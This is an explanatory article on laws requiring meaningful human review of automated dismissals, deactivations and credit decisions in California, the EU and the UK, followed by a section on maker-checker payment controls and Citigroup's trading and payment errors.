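The earlier drafts required an "independent investigation", so a reviewer would have had to look beyond the scan log. The final wording came after a veto and several rounds of amendments.

State senator Jerry McNerney first tried in 2025 with SB 7, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act. Newsom vetoed it that October. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. He also thought its limits on the tools themselves were too broad. For example, it would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input, and he considered those ratings a useful way to reward good staff.

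Newsom said he shared McNerney's concern about discipline and dismissal but wanted to see first how well California's forthcoming privacy regulations worked. He did not object to human review itself. Legislators had already removed workers' rights to sue and to appeal from the bill before the veto, according to CSDA (2025), an association of local public agencies. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto of what it called a "sweeping approach" and asked for a more targeted one.

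McNerney's second bill, SB 947, dropped the advance notices and left out job applicants, but its March draft went further than SB 7 in other ways. The draft required an investigation even when a system only "assisted" a decision (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, *SB 947*, 2026). It also kept the limit on customer ratings that Newsom had just criticised. Legislators then narrowed the bill over the summer.

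| | 26 March | 4 June | 16 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review required when the system | Assists | Is primarily relied on | Is primarily relied on | Is primarily relied on |
| Reviewer's task | Independent investigation | Independent investigation | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| Contractors and deactivation | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
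| Workers can sue under the bill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What workers can obtain | Copy of their data, plus the supporting evidence | Copy of their data, plus the supporting evidence | Copy of their data, plus the supporting evidence | Description of their data |

The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes the 4 June draft, the last one in the table that let workers bring their own cases. The investigation requirement stayed in the bill longer. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates the last amendment to 21 August, nine days before the Assembly passed the bill. The marked-up version in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that this amendment removed that requirement, the coverage of contractors and almost every mention of deactivation.

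An analysis for the Senate dated 30 August still quoted McNerney's statement that the bill required "independent verification" of discipline, termination and deactivation decisions, although by then the bill no longer covered deactivation and the verification did not have to be independent of the system's data. At an earlier hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, McNerney had argued that people should make these decisions because they apply "judgment, context, and compassion", none of which is needed to recount a scan log.

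### The dispute over the burden on employers

A coalition of employers' groups led by the Chamber of Commerce had objected to the March draft, and later amendments met most of its objections. The coalition complained that the bill treated a system that contributed 1% to a decision like one that contributed 99%, and legislators limited the duty to cases where the employer relies primarily on the system. It argued that handing over the evidence behind a dismissal would expose confidential interviews and legal advice, and the final text requires only a description of the worker's data. It also warned that a ban on predicting workers' behaviour could stop banks from detecting fraud by their own staff, and the August amendment removed that ban.

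Uber and Lyft objected to covering contractors. They said that Proposition 22, a ballot measure on app-based drivers, already governed appeals against deactivation, and that a 2025 law let ride-hailing drivers bargain over the process. But drivers can appeal only after losing access to work, and bargaining helps only once there is an agreement. The unions' examples had included drivers for Amazon Flex, a delivery service whose app could deactivate its contractors for late deliveries even when a traffic jam or a locked gate caused the delay. The final law does not protect contractors like them.

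The coalition still opposed the bill in late August. It said that compliance would be a significant burden, that any misstep would lead to costly litigation "for even the smallest of employers", and that the law would discourage tools that can reduce bias. The litigation argument is weaker now because the final text gives workers no right of their own to sue. The direct cost of review also looks modest for a small employer. At $300 a review, a firm that dismisses 20 people a year would spend $6,000 even if software prompted every dismissal, plus notices and legal advice. A large employer would pay more, roughly in proportion to its dismissals.

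The effect on useful tools is harder to judge. Some employers may avoid the paperwork by giving up a scoring system that is fairer than the managers it replaced. Others may keep the system and claim they don't rely on it much. The coalition's arguments in the bill analyses include no figures on either possibility.

Local governments had different objections. They said their union contracts already let staff appeal, and that nobody had given them specific examples of public employers misusing these systems. The second point is fair, since the cases supporters cited came mostly from private companies and platforms.

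The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, replied that employers could keep using the software as long as a person oversaw it. It cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20% of those, which would be about 12% of all the managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. But the survey counted decisions about raises as well as dismissals, so it doesn't measure how many people were dismissed without human review.

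The clearest case in the legislative record is that of Diallo, a software developer. His former manager had been laid off and had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system then cancelled his access to the building and his work accounts, and security escorted him out. His current manager could do nothing about it. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

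It is not obvious that SB 947 would have helped him. His contract may have made him a contractor, and the law excludes software that manages access. A reviewer who looked only at the system's data would have seen an expired contract, just as the software did. On the other hand, a duty to have somebody corroborate the dismissal would probably have led to a phone call to his manager, who could then have stopped it. **For errors like this one, the main benefit of the law may be that someone has the authority to say no.**

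Researchers appear in the record mainly as critics of the software. The Assembly privacy committee quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote that predictive AI "often does not work at all". It also cites a 2023 study in which Angelina Wang and colleagues examined 47 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and found that such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits. This criticism applies better to software that predicts who will quit than to a count of parcels. Wang and her colleagues argued that the companies building and using the tools should have to show that the tools are not harmful. SB 947 adopts only a small part of this proposal, because an employer has to prove that it followed the procedure but not that its scores are any good.

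### Proof, penalties and waivers

The August amendment also sets the rule on proof, which applies in proceedings over the duties to avoid relying solely on an automated system, to corroborate its output and to set aside unsupported output. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules on review and notice.

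This should help, because the employer holds the records. But "deactivation" is probably a mistake here, since the same amendment removed the word from the rest of the bill. The intended word was probably "termination", which appears at the end of the same sentence. An employer accused over a dismissal could still argue that the burden of proof never shifts to it, although a court might answer that a dismissal for low productivity is disciplinary anyway.

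The larger difficulty is that a case may never start. Workers will usually learn about the system from the notice, which an employer has to send only if it relied primarily on the system. An employer that decides, rightly or wrongly, that it did not will send no notice, so the worker may not know there is anything to complain about.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Earlier drafts required the commissioner to do so, but the final text makes it optional. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a review costs $300, an employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected the state to catch at least 60% of its violations. If the missing notice counted as a second violation, the threshold would be 30%.

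The state will probably catch a far smaller share. The commissioner's office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year, and estimated that investigating 285 more cases would cost about $5.1 million, or nearly $18,000 each, about 36 times the $500 penalty. (The complaint estimate assumed that the bill covered contractors, so the final law should produce fewer complaints.) Employers have more to fear from a lawsuit by the commissioner or a prosecutor, who can ask for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law also lists reinstatement as a possible remedy. A few well-chosen lawsuits would probably deter employers more than the penalty does.

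A union can waive SB 947's protections in a collective agreement if the agreement does so explicitly, sets out wages and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't define that last phrase. A union could use it to bargain for stronger protection than the statute provides, such as a meeting with the worker before any dismissal prompted by a score. A weak union might accept a vague promise that could leave its members with less protection than their non-union colleagues. Local governments feared that the condition would force them to negotiate over software that hospitals need.

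The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated SB 947 and the other bills signed that day as the strongest limits on AI in the country. For dismissals, California does not leave everything to the employer, but much of the protection now depends on how the commissioner and the courts interpret "primarily" and "corroborate".

### The EU's rule for platform workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, aims to protect the drivers and couriers whom California left out. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website using automated monitoring or decision-making. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. They do not extend to an ordinary warehouse, where the employer must follow national dismissal law and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

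Article 10 requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It has no threshold like California's "primarily", so a platform cannot avoid the rule by playing down the software's role. California also requires the person only to corroborate the decision, rather than make it.

The directive does not list what that person must examine. A platform could show an employee a driver's fraud score and a button, and claim that the employee made the decision by pressing it. Whether a court would accept that claim depends on how much human involvement the law requires.

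Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. SB 947 has no such requirements for reviewers. The directive gives these guarantees to the staff who oversee and evaluate the effects of decisions, however, and it is less clear that they cover an employee who only approves deactivations. A member state could clarify this in its own law.

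Platforms must also tell workers, by their first working day, the grounds on which they may lose their account. If a platform closes an account, Article 11 requires it to give the worker written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the training and authority for that role.

The worker can then ask the platform to review the decision. The platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If it cannot correct the decision, it must pay compensation.

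A courier who earns €600 a week might lose her account because she delivered 14 of 60 orders late. She would receive the reasons the same day, so she could explain that one restaurant had handed over 11 of those orders late. A reviewer working from delivery times alone would miss this. But if the platform took the full two weeks to reply, she would lose €1,200 while she waited. Asking her about the restaurant before closing the account would avoid the loss, though the directive does not clearly require the platform to ask.

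At least every two years, the platform must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating how its automated systems' decisions affect workers. If it finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent further infringements, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. This audit could expose a fault that reviewing a single decision would not, such as a face-recognition check that locks out far more dark-skinned drivers than others.

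### Most member states missed the deadline

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), which EUobserver published the next day. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted three compliant countries, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with those three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a report for the Hungarian news site 444.

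The delay matters because a directive binds governments. Until a state transposes it, a courier there generally cannot enforce it in court against a private platform, although judges should interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Those in the other 23 countries must for now rely on the GDPR and any existing national rules.

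By Simet and Bacciarelli's count, about half of the states that had not acted by 1 December were debating bills. Late states risk fines. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Stawiska also reported that unions warned that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws in the process.

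### Colorado's review comes afterwards

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and has since replaced it with a narrower one. The original act let people appeal a harmful automated decision, including one about their job, and have a person review it where technically feasible. Under the replacement, a worker can still ask for human review after an adverse outcome, but the employer does not need anyone's approval before acting on the software's output.

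An appeal can still correct more errors than a poor checkpoint. Of the 50 workers whom the packing software wrongly recommends for dismissal, reviewers who look only at the scan log save at most ten. If 30% of the 50 appeal, and a reviewer who hears their side reinstates 80% of those, 12 get their jobs back. But those 12 go without pay in the meantime, and the 35 who never appealed stay dismissed. A reviewer who was equally good at spotting errors, but heard all 50 workers before they were dismissed, would save 40.

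## When human involvement counts in law

If any signature counted as human involvement, an employer could easily evade a rule against decisions made solely by software by having someone sign them. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much a reviewer must do before the law treats a decision as human. They mostly ask whether the reviewer could change the result and whether they considered anything besides the software's output.

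### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right covers decisions made by ordinary software as well as AI, so it can apply even to an idle-time counter. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

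The article protects people but not companies, so most large business payments fall outside it. It applies when a bank's software turns down somebody's €480,000 mortgage, but not when software pays or blocks a company's €480,000 invoice.

The law allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

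Employers can rarely rely on these exceptions. Regulators doubt that workers can freely consent to something their employer asks for, and a fully automated dismissal is hard to justify as necessary if a manager could have made the decision. An employer that uses scores will usually try to stay outside Article 22 by having a person decide.

Human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic, according to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Metikoš (2023) summarises in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and is expected to consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

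A reviewer's signature should not take a decision outside Article 22 if the reviewer lacks authority or competence. For example, a shift supervisor who can see a worker's score but needs head office's permission to depart from it lacks authority, while a payroll clerk who is allowed to cancel any dismissal but has never learned what the score measures lacks competence.

In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published more practical guidance, *Better decision-making with AI*. It warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a review, and it lists questions for organisations about people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the regulator argued in an earlier draft that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted.

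None of these requirements sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A competent reviewer with full authority could read every file, miss nine in ten errors and still count as meaningful human involvement. A company that passes the test has shown that a person took part in the decision, but not that the person made it more accurate.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same standard in April 2023 in three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The British App Drivers & Couriers Union supported the drivers.

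One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, Uber said that its software had looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team in Kraków, Poland, had then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required these employees to analyse facts beyond the software's information. Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final, and its messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud.

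Uber's review process formally had two reviewers and written instructions. The court of first instance had accepted it, according to Turner (2023), a barrister on the drivers' side. But the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", and held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated.

Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

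The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court found that the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

The four cases differ mostly in their evidence. The court found that Uber had not shown what the Kraków employees did. It did not find that they had approved cases without reading them. Uber's protocols recorded only what the employees were supposed to do. A log showing that the team had cleared, say, 120 of 1,000 flagged drivers after checking their trips would have been better evidence.

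An interview is useful but not conclusive evidence. A manager can listen to the driver and then approve the recommendation regardless of what the driver said. A reviewer who spends two hours on the trip data without phoning the driver may do better work but leave the company with less to show a court. Still, the court had good reason to give the interview weight, because the driver often knows something the data do not include, such as who else was using the phone.

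### What the drivers won

Metikoš reports that the court required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind the automated decisions and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. The companies argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court held that protecting those secrets did not justify withholding everything.

In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. The penalties came to €584,000, according to ADCU, the drivers' union.

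According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the way Ola allocated rides. The court granted most of the requests across the three cases. But it ruled that the right to this information covers only solely automated decisions, which Metikoš criticises. Under that ruling, if a genuine reviewer makes the final decision, the worker loses the right to learn how the score worked, even if the score was crucial. Metikoš prefers the view of Austria's data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

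His objection is strong, because a reviewer who trusts a faulty score may not notice the fault, and a worker who cannot find out how the score works has little chance of pointing it out. Under the court's reading, an employer that improves its review can owe its workers less explanation.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly over deactivations in which no person took part. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists these as temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. They took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice. CNIL, the French authority, received the original complaint from 171 French drivers.

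Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Toby Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

Both accounts could be true of different decisions. CNIL's list does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, which Uber said its risk team had reviewed in the Amsterdam case. A company can hold the final decision for human review and still let software impose the suspension that comes before it. Platforms generally pay by the ride, so a suspended driver earns nothing while waiting for the review.

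The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. PPC Land reports that courts have annulled, or companies are challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Even so, a company deciding whether to pay for reviewers faces a much greater financial risk from the Dutch authority than from California's $500 penalty under SB 947.

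### When the score is the decision

In the Uber case, the same company ran the software and employed the reviewers, but often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. Each can then deny responsibility, the first by saying it only supplied a number and the second by saying a member of its staff made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

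The court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's software clearly produced the score automatically, and the dispute was about whether a score could be a decision.

The court held that a credit agency has already made a decision under Article 22 when it calculates a person's score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. As evidence of the score's effect, it relied on the German court's finding that the bank refused consumers with too low a score "in almost all cases".

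The court also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank to explain the score, but the bank would generally not know how the agency had calculated it. The agency would know but would have no duty to explain. Treating the score as the decision gives the agency that duty.

Under the ruling, the agency can still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards that go with that exception. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

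#### A loan and a dismissal

Suppose a bank uses a credit agency's scores, and a loan officer signs every refusal. If the bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below its cut-off, the agency's score is probably itself a decision, despite the officer's signature. If the bank lends to 40 of those 100 after checking their payslips and savings, the score carries much less weight, and the agency has a good argument that it made no decision.

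The same reasoning can apply to a dismissal. Suppose a software company sells retailers a theft-risk score for cashiers. Over a year, 200 cashiers at one chain score above the limit, and the chain's HR managers dismiss 194 of them. A dismissed cashier could argue that the software company made the decision when it calculated the score, and ask the company to explain the calculation. That explanation would be valuable because the HR manager may know only the score.

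The ruling applies less clearly when the employer calculates the score itself. The court was worried about a gap between the company that calculates a score and the company that acts on it, but here the employer does both. A court would more likely ask, as the Amsterdam judges did, whether the reviewer contributed anything meaningful to the decision.

Neither approach sets a percentage. As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores. The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly".

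A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. Suppose software is wrong in 1% of its dismissal recommendations, and perfect reviewers stop every wrong dismissal and no right ones. They would approve 99% of the recommendations. The reviewers in the earlier dismissal example, who missed half the errors, would approve about 95%, so judging by agreement alone would make the perfect reviewers look more like rubber stamps.

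An employer in that position would need to show that its reviewers reached the same answer independently, for example from till records and camera footage. The ruling does not exclude this argument, because a reviewer who would have dismissed the cashier on the footage alone has not drawn strongly on the score. But an employer that keeps a record only of the approvals will find this hard to prove.

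In February 2025, the Court of Justice expanded what people can learn about such scores. A telecoms company had refused someone a mobile phone contract because of a negative credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*, an article by the law firm Stibbe, describes the result as a right to an explanation of how the automated decision came about.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

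The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would replace the individual right in the article with a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, according to PPC Land.

That last change matters most for dismissals. At present, a platform can hardly claim that it needs to close accounts automatically when a manager could do it. Under the proposal, it could argue that removing fraudulent drivers is necessary for the contract, and that the availability of a manager is irrelevant. The driver could still ask for human intervention, but only after losing the account, so human review would in effect become an appeal instead of a check before dismissal.

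An appeal helps only people who know they can make one. In a survey published by the Dutch authority in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected that the proposal would abandon the current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states have been less keen on the idea. Their first compromise draft in February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to Lexie White's *EU member states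 finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 remains the law until the two agree.

### California's three-part test

California defines human involvement more precisely than the EU. The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include dismissals and loan refusals.

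The regulations apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must meet three requirements:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
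3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second requirement is the most demanding. In the warehouse example, the reviewer only recounted the parcels in the scan log. That review might satisfy SB 947, but it would probably fail the privacy regulations because the reviewer ignored the dispatch records, which were relevant.

A business that fails the test faces milder consequences than in the EU. It may still use the software, but it must tell workers beforehand and explain on request how it used the software in their case. It must also let them opt out or, if it doesn't, let them appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Under these regulations, a Californian employer can therefore choose between a proper review before the dismissal and an appeal after it.

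An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. Under that wording, an employer with a conscientious reviewer could still have had duties if the score was a key factor. The final version gives employers an incentive to use a real reviewer but, like the Amsterdam ruling, gives workers no right to an explanation when the employer does so.

The regulations cover for-profit businesses above certain sizes, so small employers and public bodies are mostly exempt. They affect banks less than their mention of loans suggests, because California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

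### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The high-risk list includes AI systems used for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers, and for assessing people's creditworthiness. It excludes systems used to detect financial fraud and has no entry for ordinary supplier payments or trades.

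Having a person sign off on a system's recommendations does not remove the system from the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but never those that profile people. Software that ranks workers by their productivity almost certainly profiles them.

Article 14 requires the companies that make these systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is an unusual requirement in a statute. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives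 before introducing a high-risk system at work.

Neither article requires a person to approve dismissals or loans before they take effect. Article 14 does require two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. An employer could satisfy the act with a trained supervisor who watches the system and can stop it, even if nobody approves each dismissal in advance. The employer would also have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to each dismissal.

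The EU has postponed these duties for employment and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on fixed dates in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Council gave final approval in June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Once the relevant provisions apply, the act will partly address Metikoš's complaint. A person significantly affected by a high-risk system's output will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role, even if the system did not make the final decision.

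### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. The new part of the UK GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Regulators had already interpreted the old article this way.

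The larger change is that the UK now generally allows solely automated decisions, although it keeps tight limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest it. UK data protection law therefore no longer prevents an employer from letting software dismiss a worker and offering a human review afterwards. Unfair dismissal law still might, because tribunals usually expect an employer to hear an employee's side first. But it protects only employees who have worked for the employer long enough, and many platform workers are not employees.

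The statute gives little guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, and a minister can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count. Those regulations could help employers by settling doubtful cases, or weaken the test if the minister set a low standard.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, wrote its best-known guidance for the old law. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* describes the restricted decisions as those with "no human involvement". Read literally, that would let any signature count as involvement. The ICO is stricter in its guidance on AI, where it expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence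 to go against the system. This remains a sensible reading of "meaningful", since the new statute uses the same idea.

An employer with staff in all these places could use California's three requirements as a basic standard for its reviewers. It could also have them speak to the worker, since such a conversation distinguished the one driver who lost in Amsterdam from the three who won. The rules differ more in what happens when human involvement is inadequate.

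| Rule | When a person's part is enough | If it is not enough | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and considers all relevant data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | May 2018 |
| SCHUFA ruling | Whoever acts on the score does not draw strongly on it | The score itself is a decision under Article 22 | December 2023 |
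| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The involvement is meaningful | The decision is usually lawful, but the person can contest it and obtain human intervention | February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | The business must give notice, explain on request, and offer an opt-out or a human appeal | January 2027 |
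| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers have the competence, training, authority and support they need | The organisation is in breach and risks a fine, even if the individual decision was right | December 2027 |

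## How high-value transactions are approved

Companies use financial controls, most of which are older than AI, to prevent errors such as software paying the wrong supplier. Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect them against these errors. The main control is maker-checker, in which a checker must approve the transaction a maker has prepared. An AI agent can now be the maker, which puts more strain on the checker and on the controls around both.

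### One payment, several controls

Before the €480,000 invoice from the earlier example reaches an approver, several people should have handled different parts of the purchase. The purchasing department orders the goods, and the warehouse records their arrival. One finance employee enters the supplier's bank details, and another prepares the payment. After the approver releases the payment, somebody else compares the bank statement with the company's books (reconciliation). If one employee could both add suppliers and prepare payments, they could invent a supplier and pay it, and the approver would see an invoice that matched the supplier file.

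Approval limits set the largest payment each person can approve. A team leader might approve payments up to €10,000, a finance manager up to €100,000 and the chief financial officer up to €1 million. A senior approver can better judge whether the company should spend the money, but usually knows less about the invoice itself and has less time to read it.

Above the highest limit, companies often require *dual authorisation*, approval by two people. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of wrong payments. If their mistakes are independent, two approvers catch 84% and three catch almost 94%. But if 30% of the errors don't show on the approval screen, and each approver independently catches six in seven of the rest, two together catch only about 69%, even though each still catches 60%. A third adds about one percentage point.

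The phone call in the earlier example, to a supplier whose bank details had changed, is a *call-back*. It gives the approver information that isn't on the screen, but only if the approver uses a number that the company had before the request arrived, because a thief who forged the invoice will answer the number printed on it. Asking the supplier to read out the account number is also safer than reading it to them and asking them to confirm it.

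Some companies also delay the release of payments, for instance by waiting 24 hours before sending money to an account they have never paid. The delay gives the real supplier, or a colleague doing the reconciliation, time to notice a problem, though it detects nothing by itself.

The last control is a limit in the software. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* distinguishes a *hard block*, which an individual trader cannot override, from a *soft block*, which the trader can dismiss to proceed with the trade. A company needs a hard block for amounts that could never be right, while a soft block suits amounts that are unusual but sometimes right.

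### Three mistakes at Citigroup

The American bank Citigroup made three enormous mistakes between 2020 and 2024 that show how these controls fail. People made all three without AI.

#### The Revlon loan

Citigroup was the agent on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. In August 2020, it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest but also paid off the $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

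Three people approved the mistaken payment, according to Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 ruling in New York. To make the intended payment, staff had to enter it in the loan software as if Revlon were repaying everything, then divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields. The maker and the checker, who worked for an outsourcing company in India, and the Citigroup manager who gave the final approval all believed that one field was enough.

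The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. Since $7.8 million was supposed to leave, the warning was consistent with both the correct payment and the wrong one. The third approver added little protection because he shared the misunderstanding of the other two. A line showing the total to be sent, about $900 million, would probably have been more useful to him than both earlier checks.

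Staff found the error during reconciliation the next day, after the money had reached the lenders. Some lenders returned it, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeal court reversed his decision in September 2022, partly because the lenders had been on notice that the transfer was a mistake. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running page on the case, records settlements with all ten that December, so recovering the money took more than two years.

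#### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm £27.8 million.

The order software responded with a pop-up containing 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England found that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once. A second pop-up then showed a single figure, the roughly $196 billion left after the hard blocks. That was about 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The first pop-up's poor design therefore explains only part of what happened, because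 the second was short and showed the key figure.

The hard blocks worked far better than the warnings, but Citigroup had set them badly. The limit on an order in any one company's shares was $2 billion, and the average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders could pass. London had no hard block on the value of a whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013.

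Citigroup's trading system then blocked a few more orders and began selling the remaining $189 billion. The trader had chosen a method that spreads sales over the day, so the system sold in small slices, which worked much like a delayed release. Other automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the basket. A broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

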